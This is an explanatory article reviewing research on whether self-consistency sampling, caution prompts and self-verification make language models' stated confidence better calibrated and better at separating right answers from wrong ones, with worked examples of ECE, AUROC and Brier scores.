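# Whether self-consistency, caution prompts and extra verification make a language model's stated confidence more reliable

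## What stated confidence is and how its reliability is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so a user may want to know how far to trust a particular reply. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model, which will give a number, such as 90%, or a phrase, such as "fairly sure". This is its stated confidence (papers also say "verbal" or "verbalised" confidence), and the number is often too high. Three easy and common remedies are to ask several times and compare the answers, to tell the model to be careful, and to have it check its own answer. Whether they make the number more reliable depends partly on what "reliable" means, because the word covers at least two properties and a remedy can improve one without changing the other.

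### How a user obtains the number

Researchers get a model to state its confidence by adding an instruction to the question. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) lists early wordings, some of which ask for a confidence category and others for a rating from 0 to 10. Newer experiments mostly require a probability in a fixed format that a program can read. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told each model to give an answer and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the answer was right. In one of their examples, the claim is that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world, and the reply is "False" with a confidence of 0.85. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option and used the chosen option's probability as the model's confidence.

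A model's stated confidence is different from the probabilities with which it produces text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with the letter C, the probability of "C" can also serve as a confidence score. But it measures how likely the model is to write C next, which is not quite the chance that C is right. Michael and colleagues compared the two scores for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They had asked the models to reason in writing first, and once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is nearly certain to follow, however poor the reasoning was. The token probabilities were higher than the stated ones and, in most cases, slightly worse calibrated.

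Most APIs for the leading commercial models also do not return token probabilities, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Stated confidence is appealing largely because it needs no special access. Its weakness is that it is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. This is a fair warning, but measurements on recent models show that the stated number usually carries some information about correctness.

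### The three defences

Suppose a user asks which desert is the largest in the world, and a model answers that it is the Sahara and states 90%. (On the usual definition, which goes by low precipitation, the answer is Antarctica.)

Self-consistency means sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most common one. The answers can differ because the software normally picks each token partly at random. Asked ten times, the model might say the Sahara eight times and Antarctica twice. The user then keeps the Sahara as the answer and uses the agreement rate, here 80%, as the confidence score in place of the model's stated number. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and a program must be able to compare them, which is easy for a letter or a name but awkward for a long piece of code.

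A caution prompt is an instruction to be careful, conservative or less certain when giving a confidence. If the user added "Be conservative, and do not overstate your confidence" to the desert question, the model might again answer the Sahara, but now with 70% confidence. Mild versions are common even in research. Several of Michael and colleagues' templates contain the line "Give special consideration to how confident you should be", and five of the six ask for an honest probability. The models were still overconfident, but the researchers did not ask the same questions both with and without those lines, so we cannot tell whether the lines helped.

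In self-verification, the same model judges an answer it has already given. Asked whether its reply about the Sahara is correct, the model might recall that Antarctica counts as a desert and withdraw the answer, or it might repeat it with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues test a version for longer tasks, in which the same model, in a second call, reads the whole record of the work and estimates the chance that the task succeeded. An external check, such as consulting an atlas, differs because it brings in evidence that the model did not produce.

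### Calibration and discrimination

Take $N$ answers. Let $p_i$ be the confidence that the model states for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it states,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = v) = v .$$

Of the answers at 80%, then, 80% should be right. The crudest test of this is the average gap, which Michael and colleagues take as their measure of overconfidence:

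$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y_i .$$

The sign of the difference between a model's average stated confidence and its accuracy shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model whose stated confidence is far too high on hard questions and far too low on easy ones can score zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling between groups. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence $\bar p_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar y_b$ in each bin, drops the sign, and averages with weights according to the number $n_b$ of answers in the bin:

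$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar p_b - \bar y_b\,\bigr| .$$

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on the choice of bins, which matters for language models because they often state round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) points out that several recent models often state probabilities exactly on the edge of a bin, so the rule for handling edges can shift the score. An answer at exactly 0.9, for example, may go in the bin below or the bin above. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an extra one for answers at exactly 1.0.

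Discrimination is the other property. It concerns how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a right answer picked at random scores above a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half. If $R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr).$$

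*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines AUROC as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold for accepting an answer falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

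The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer it to ECE because it needs no bins and because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true belief. The proof takes one line. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score for stating $p$ is

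$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. The same formula supplies a benchmark for guessing. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% can expect a score of $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$.

### Ten answers

A small example shows how the measures can give different results. A model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. The table shows three sets of confidence scores it might have assigned to them.

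| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the seven right, 50% on the three wrong | 0.22 | 0.082 | 1 |

In the top row, all ten answers fall in one bin with mean confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so the ECE is 0.20. The Brier score is $(7 \times 0.1^2 + 3 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.25$. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

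Lowering every score to 70% reduces ECE to 0 and the Brier score to $(7 \times 0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.7^2)/10 = 0.21$, but AUROC stays at 0.5. The scores are now perfectly calibrated, but they still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a user with time to check three of the ten would still have to choose them at random. Splitting the Brier score into its components shows the same thing. The original 0.25 consisted of 0.04 for the wrong level (the gap of 0.2, squared) and 0.21 for the failure to tell the answers apart, and lowering the scores removed only the 0.04.

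The bottom row has a slightly worse ECE than the top row, but a user who can check only three answers would catch all three errors. Its scores are also easy to correct by recalibration, which means adjusting scores afterwards with a rule fitted on questions whose answers are known. If the pattern held on new questions, such a rule could move the 90s up to 100% and the 50s down to 0%. Recalibration could not separate right answers from wrong ones in the top row, because any rule based only on the score would keep its ten equal scores equal. A fall in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has made confidence more useful.

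Real data show much the same pattern. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares confidence scores for 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 in an image-based task, 296 of them correct. The raw token probabilities averaged 0.973 and had an ECE of 0.442. Rescaling them by a constant cut the ECE to 0.157 but changed AUROC only from 0.644 to 0.623, which is within the margin of error. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.152 without rescaling and an AUROC of 0.648, so it was much better calibrated than the raw token probabilities but no better at identifying errors.

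### How large the gap is

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of prompts and sampling methods, found that models' stated confidence tends to be too high. The broadest recent measurement is a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues (May 2026), which covers eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six are chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

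The models answered true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT-AR) and reading questions from the SAT (SAT-EN). In a fifth set, HaluEval, the researchers supplied answers, about half of them false, told the model that the answers were its own, and asked only for the probability that each was right. The sixth set, LifeEval, was new. Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

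That average combines underconfidence on some kinds of question with overconfidence on others. On the science and reading questions, nearly every model was underconfident: o3 was right on 98% of the science questions but stated 83% confidence. On the logic puzzles, four models answered at least 95% correctly, while the other seven answered between 29% and 45% correctly and stated between 64% and 90% confidence. These puzzle figures are rough because only 86 puzzles remained after the data was cleaned. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The size of a model's overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how the questions were chosen. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is an extreme case because it includes only questions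 that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. At its launch, the models were right less than 10% of the time, with calibration errors above 80% on a measure closely related to ECE.

LifeEval attempts to vary difficulty while holding everything else constant. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from United States life tables by adding up the probability of death at each age inside the window. The models stated an average chance of 34.2% for the one-year window, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year window, where it was 92.0%.

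In this set, chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. This rounding creates ties, which limit how finely a score can rank answers. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

The high correlation of 0.94 does not show that the models' stated confidence is at the right level, because a correlation, like AUROC, ignores the general level of the scores. It also seems to rest on LifeEval, the only set where an actual probability exists. There, the question itself shows how difficult it is, since a one-year window is clearly harder to hit than a twenty-year one. Spotting one's own mistake in a logic puzzle is a different task, and on those puzzles Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the five models, stated 81% confidence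 but was right 42% of the time. Memorized life tables may also have helped on LifeEval. In a contamination check, at least half of the replies from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used values from those tables. Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, since the two Claude reasoning models showed almost no such use and still had a lower ECE on LifeEval (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model.

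### Newer models

Researchers have since tested models from 2026, but on different questions, so the results can't be read as a trend continuing from those above. In a July 2026 paper, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave fifteen models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses every answer and accurately states their chance of being right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so overconfidence is not universal.

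Zhang and colleagues report ECE and AUROC for stated confidence on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on medical questions in late September 2026 and reported the results in *Jev in Medicine*, a preprint they mark as preliminary.

| Model | Questions | Right | ECE | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
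| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MMLU-Pro | 87% | 0.025 | 0.851 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 89% | 0.076 | 0.809 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SuperGPQA | 67% | 0.059 | 0.696 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SuperGPQA | 71% | 0.222 | 0.659 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical examination | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
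| GPT-6 Sol | Diagnostic cases | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |

The two SuperGPQA rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same questions. Claude's calibration error is about a quarter of Gemini's, but the two models rank right answers above wrong ones about equally well. GPT-6 Sol ranks its answers fairly well on the medical examination, but its stated confidence averages 97% while its accuracy is 83%. It gave a confidence of 90% or more for 180 of its 237 wrong answers on that examination.

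The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a mean stated confidence of about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a chart-reading quiz, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Models can differ much more on an unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and sexes of their writers. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 67% and was right 94% of the time. The study used only three texts, chosen because they run against stereotype, so it shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

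*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found another wide gap between stated confidence and accuracy, this time in research mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, then tried to resolve them. It gave these forecasts before any attempt, so they differ from confidence in a finished answer. Over the 87 valid problems, the mean forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every problem would have given. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714, though this estimate rests on only nine successes. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70, so the forecasts could have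 helped a mathematician choose which problems to try first, even though they were much too high.

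## Three views of what the defences can do

Researchers disagree about the three defences mainly because they disagree about where a stated confidence comes from. Some hold that a model has usable information about its own uncertainty, and that a well-chosen question or repeated sampling can draw it out (the elicitation view). Others hold that the model is imitating how people write about confidence, and that the number it gives is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, so a defence can change the number without making it more reliable (the imitation view). A third group thinks the information exists inside the model but isn't reflected in what it says, so developers must train the model to express it or measure it from outside (the readout view).

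### The elicitation view

A language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to give each possible continuation a probability that roughly matches how often it occurs. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to whether answers are correct. They show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability it gives to "True", which they call P(True). They also define P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that the model will get a question right, before any answer is proposed. They reason that if a model is calibrated on such questions, it must have some knowledge of what it knows.

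Most people, however, use models that have had further training on human ratings of their replies. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out that this training rewards a model for putting its probability on the reply people like best, and no longer for matching how often each answer would be right. The token probabilities may become less reliable even though the model keeps the underlying knowledge, so they ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* notes that a stated confidence also applies to the meaning of an answer, whereas token probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

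The case for asking a better question comes from psychology. People are overconfident partly because they settle on one idea and stop looking for others, and having to consider the opposite makes them less so. Tian and colleagues therefore ask the model for several guesses, with a probability for each. A model that first answers the Sahara when asked for the largest desert may give Antarctica as its second guess, and any probability it gives Antarctica leaves less for the Sahara. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* adds prompting methods based on the same analogy with people. One method asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplies them, so five steps at 90% give 59%. Another shows the model its finished answer in a new conversation, because people find mistakes more easily in other people's work than in their own.

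Repeated sampling relies on a different premise, that a system is uncertain if several runs disagree, whatever confidence it states. This premise comes from older work on groups of classifiers. Kadavath and colleagues combine the two ideas by showing the model many of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them.

The analogy with people is weakest for self-verification, because a model in a fresh conversation has the same parameters as the model that made the mistake, while a colleague who checks my arithmetic has a different memory and different habits. Kadavath and colleagues concede that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, and that in the set-up they tested a model cannot distinguish text it wrote from text that someone else supplied.

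### The imitation view

The imitation view starts from the claim in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model learns how people express confidence. The paper also argues that larger models will not fix the problem, because it lies in what the models learn from, and that calibration has to come from outside, for example through recalibration. Its authors are all affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and propose a rival kind of model, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

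Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, supply the premise that matters most for caution prompts. They contend that a model keeps its confidence high whatever the input and changes it substantially only when told to. If so, a model that reads "be conservative" simply writes a smaller number. Suppose the prompt turns every confidence $p$ into $g(p)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. Then

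$$p_i > p_j \iff g(p_i) > g(p_j),$$

so AUROC stays the same, just as it did when every score in the ten-answer example fell to 70%. The prompt can also do harm. If a model is right 95% of the time and states 85%, a prompt that takes off ten points doubles the gap. And if the model rounds, so that its former 90s and 80s both become 70, a useful distinction disappears.

Good calibration would not by itself refute this view. Obadinma and Zhu argue that a model could become calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. It might state 70% on a certain kind of question because careful writers do so, without having assessed its own answer. They also call common defences largely ineffective or counterproductive, but they are referring to rewording and filtering hostile input, not to the remedies discussed here.

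*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which studies four non-reasoning models, offers a newer version of this view. It interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready a model is to commit to an answer when it could abstain. The same interpretation can apply to self-consistency. Agreement among ten samples shows how settled a model is on an answer, even if that answer is a common mistake.

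Against self-verification, the argument is that a second look brings no new evidence. This has an exact form. Let $T$ be the truth about whether the answer is right, $K$ everything the model has to go on (its parameters and the text in front of it), and $V$ its verdict on a second look. The verdict depends on the truth only through $K$, so the data-processing inequality, a theorem that *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* uses for a related purpose, gives

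$$I(T;V) \le I(T;K),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of checking can take the verdict past what $K$ contains. But the same limit applies to the first answer, which may have used only a little of $K$. A student who rereads an exam paper has no new evidence either, and still finds mistakes. The inequality therefore separates self-verification from an external check, which enlarges $K$, but it doesn't prove that self-verification is useless.

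The broader argument has a similar gap. A stated confidence can be informative even though it is generated text, since the model's answers are also generated text and are often right. The claim that "the model has learned how people express confidence" describes learning from human writing, and may not apply to a model whose training rewarded or penalized its stated numbers according to whether its answers were right.

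### The readout view

Proponents of the readout view recommend that kind of training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes poor stated confidence as a "readout failure", in which the model has an internal signal of correctness but does not express it faithfully in the text it generates. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues start from the similar hypothesis that the model's internal states already contain a weak confidence signal and the difficulty is exposing it.

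Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency", offer an explanation of why prompts don't close the gap. Standard training scores each reply separately. Nothing in it compares a stated 90% with how often the model gets that question right, so nothing pushes the two together, and the authors think prompt engineering unlikely to succeed while this remains so. (By self-consistency they mean any required relation between a model's replies to related inputs, which is much broader than taking the most common of several answers.)

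They define calibration as a case of self-description: the model has to describe its own expected behaviour faithfully. Before answering a question, it states a probability $p$ of getting it right. One then samples $N$ answers and sets $a_i$ to 1 if answer $i$ is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The measure of consistency is

$$\phi_{\text{cal}} = \text{score}\Bigl(p,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\Bigr),$$

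where the score is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

The desert question shows how this differs from an agreement rate. Eight of the ten sampled answers were the Sahara, giving it an agreement rate of 80%, but only the two Antarctica answers were right, so the faithful self-description is 20%. Unlike the agreement rate, that figure can't be computed from the samples without knowing the correct answer. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot work out the $a_i$ by itself, so calibration, unlike many of their other examples, needs an outside source of truth.

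The definition is also stricter than the usual one. Let $q(x)$ be the long-run share of right answers to question $x$. If the model states $p(x) = q(x)$ on every question, then among the questions where it states $v$, the average share of right answers is $v$, which is ordinary calibration. The reverse does not hold. A model that always gets half of its questions right, and gets each of the others right 40% of the time, could state 70% throughout and be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, yet its stated confidence would be off by 30 points on every question. The definition does not require the model to distinguish between answers to the same question, so the 20% applies equally to a reply of "the Sahara" and a reply of "Antarctica". It corresponds to P(IK), whereas a user with one finished answer wants something like P(True).

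Guo and colleagues train the confidence $p$ that a model states after finishing its answer. The reward is $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. This equals one point for being right minus the Brier penalty $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an honest $p$ still earns the most on average. Without the point for being right, a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would earn as much as a right one stated at 100%.

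This reward scores one reply at a time, which suggests that the diagnosis by Pres and colleagues is slightly off for calibration. Training needs a reward that depends on both the stated number and the outcome, but it need not compare several replies. Guo and colleagues also give a reason for expecting such training to sharpen an existing signal. In their approximation, a small training step multiplies the probability of each complete response by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ the size of the step, so the step only shifts probability among responses that the model could already produce. For example, a wrong answer stated at 90% earns −0.81 and becomes less likely relative to the same answer stated at 30%, which earns −0.09.

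Instead of training the model, a developer can measure the signal without relying on the model's stated confidence. One way is to fit a small classifier to the model's internal activations. Kadavath and colleagues usually compute P(IK) this way, so their work supports the readout view as well as the elicitation view. Another way is to measure how often the model's sampled answers agree. Recalibration can then adjust that rate to match the model's accuracy.

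Pres and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for consistency in training may make it so conservative that it avoids contradiction without being useful, and they suggest also rewarding helpfulness. Training on outcomes is also difficult because it needs questions with known answers, while people mostly ask a model things they don't already know.

### Where the views part

The views lead to different predictions on four questions. Their holders have not addressed all four, so some of the entries below are inferred from their arguments.

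| Question | Elicitation view | Imitation view | Readout view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does agreement track truth? | Yes, because an uncertain model varies its answers | Only loosely; agreement shows how settled the model is | Usefully, but the rate needs recalibration |
| Does caution sort right from wrong? | Yes, if the prompt makes the model consider alternatives | No; right and wrong answers lose confidence together | Hardly, because the signal still doesn't reach the words |
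| Does a second look add evidence? | It brings out knowledge that the first answer left unused | No; the model repeats its mistake, perhaps with more confidence | Little, unless the judge has training or outside evidence |
| Does training do better? | It helps, but good prompts get much of the benefit | It teaches a better imitation, which may fail on new kinds of question | Yes, in discrimination as well as calibration |

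The dispute over agreement between samples is about how models make mistakes. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, the chance that ten samples all agree is about one in 262,000. But if it has learned a common misconception, all ten may give the same wrong answer. The error rate among unanimous answers is therefore more informative than the average agreement rate.

The test of a caution prompt is whether adding it raises the same model's AUROC on the same questions. If the bare instruction "be careful" failed this test, that would be weaker evidence against the elicitation view than it seems, because supporters of that view defend prompts that give the model a task, such as listing rival answers.

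A test of self-verification has to count both the errors the model catches and the correct answers it withdraws. Comparing self-verification with an external check on the same answers would show how much of any improvement depends on new evidence.

A fair test of training compares it with the best available prompt, on kinds of questions that the training did not cover. If training lowers only the calibration error, recalibration could do the same with less effort. A rise in AUROC on unfamiliar questions would be much harder to explain under the imitation view.

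## Whether agreement among repeated answers tracks correctness

The elicitation view predicts that agreement among repeated answers is a good guide to correctness, while the imitation view predicts that it fails when a model consistently makes the same mistake. Experiments since 2022 support both predictions, and how well agreement tracks correctness depends largely on the kind of question.

### How self-consistency works

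Self-consistency began as a way of getting better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe it in three steps. The user prompts the model to reason in writing before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. The software then samples several complete replies, which can take different routes. Finally, a program sets the reasoning aside and keeps the most common final answer. With $m$ sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, that answer is

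$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a] .$$

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM-540B took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled replies also accounted for the last 15 miles and gave the right answer, 25.

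Choosing the most common answer among 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Agreement among the samples was also highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, so Wang and colleagues proposed treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

Voting among a model's repeated answers improves accuracy only if the right answer is already the most common one. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time. A vote over 40 samples is then right about 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 10% of the time.

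### Three scores from the same five answers

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question five times and states a confidence each time.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | B | B | A | B | C |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 60% |

B wins the vote, and there are three common ways to attach a confidence to it:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

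$$\text{plain average} = \frac{80+90+95+85+60}{5} = 82\%$$

$$\text{weighted agreement} = \frac{80+90+85}{80+90+95+85+60} = 62\%$$

The plain average is still overconfident because it averages five inflated numbers. It also counts the model's stated 95% for A as support for B. In weighted agreement, the overall level of the stated numbers cancels out, so halving each number would lower the plain average to 41% but leave the weighted score at 62%. When all five answers are the same, the agreement rate and weighted agreement are both 100%, even if the model stated only 30% each time.

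The names for these measures can be confusing. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* calls weighted agreement "Avg-Conf". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, calls the plain average "verbalization sampling".

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* covers five models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B) and eight datasets, ranging from arithmetic to professional law. For the main test of sampling, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question five times, with step-by-step reasoning, and used the agreement rate as the confidence score. They compared this score with the confidence the model stated in a single reply.

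| Questions | AUROC, one stated confidence | AUROC, agreement of five |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Working out dates | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Common-sense yes-or-no questions | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Average | 0.564 | 0.730 |

The spread is probably due in part to how many wrong answers each kind of question allows. Two wrong answers to a maths problem rarely match because so many are possible, while all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. This can't explain all of the spread, because the ethics and law questions come from the same multiple-choice exam collection, and agreement tracked correctness much better on ethics.

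The researchers also tried to make the samples more varied, but both methods did worse than asking the same question again. Rewording the question each time gave an average AUROC of 0.692, and adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer, gave 0.696.

Sampling helped calibration less. Average ECE fell from 0.250 for a single stated confidence to 0.187 for the agreement rate, but a single prompt asking for several guesses, each with a probability, reached 0.178 without the four extra calls. However, that prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-3.5 solved only 22.8% of the maths problems with it, compared with 80.3% when it reasoned. The prompt's average AUROC, 0.652, was also lower than sampling's. Few users would accept much less accurate answers for slightly better calibration.

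The two ideas can be combined by asking for a ranked list of guesses several times. The ranking-based method, which the researchers call Pair-Rank, ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order of the guesses, on the assumption that a model is better at ranking two answers than at putting a number on either. It gives each answer $u$ a probability $P(u)$, such that the chance of finding $u$ above $v$ in a list is

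$$\Pr(u \text{ above } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)} ,$$

and then chooses the probabilities that make the observed lists most likely. If the Sahara stands above Antarctica in four lists out of five and no other answer appears, the best fit is 80% for the Sahara and 20% for Antarctica. On GPT-4, with five lists per question and six datasets, this cut average ECE to 0.069, from 0.120 for the plain agreement rate. Average AUROC hardly changed (0.676 against 0.669), so the ranking method corrected the level of the scores without getting better at finding errors. Weighted agreement also averaged 0.669, but it was erratic: it raised AUROC on business ethics from 0.563 to 0.844 and lowered it on maths from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than guessing.

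### A wider comparison of agreement measures

The agreement rate looks only at the winning answer. If the winner has 50% of the votes, it makes no difference whether one rival has 49% or nine rivals share the rest. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, therefore tested two alternatives. One is the gap between the two most common answers. The other uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If $k$ different answers occur with frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_k$, it equals

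$$1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} f_j \log f_j}{\log k} .$$

For the five answers above, the agreement rate is 60%, the gap is 40% and the entropy score is 13.5%. How these measures rank questions matters more than their exact values, since recalibration can correct the values.

Lyu and colleagues took 40 samples per question from eleven models on nine reasoning datasets. GPT-4's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.181 for its stated percentage, 0.119 for the agreement rate and 0.114 for the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. For GPT-3.5, the stated percentage scored 0.273 and the agreement rate 0.221. Three to five samples gave much more reliable confidence than one, and the improvement levelled off after 15 to 20.

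Asking for an explanation before the answer clearly lowered the Brier score in the larger models, but did so less reliably in the smaller ones. Part of this gain comes from more accurate answers. A model that gets 95% of questions right tends to have a lower Brier score than one that gets 60% right, even if its stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Training a model to follow instructions had the opposite effect. The Brier score of the agreement rate rose from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral-7B and from 0.202 to 0.239 for Olmo-7B, and further training on human preferences raised Olmo's score to 0.268. A change in accuracy could account for some of this too. But the rise also fits Tian and colleagues' argument about training on human ratings, since a model that favours the reply people like best would repeat the same answer more often, whether or not it is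 right. Nearly all models in use have had this kind of training, so results from models without it are likely to overstate how well the method works.

### How few values a small sample allows

With four samples, the winning answer can have one, two, three or four votes, so the agreement rate has at most four values, or three if there are only two possible answers. With so few values, many questions tie at 100%, and a user who wants to check the least reliable tenth of the answers may find no threshold that separates that tenth from the rest.

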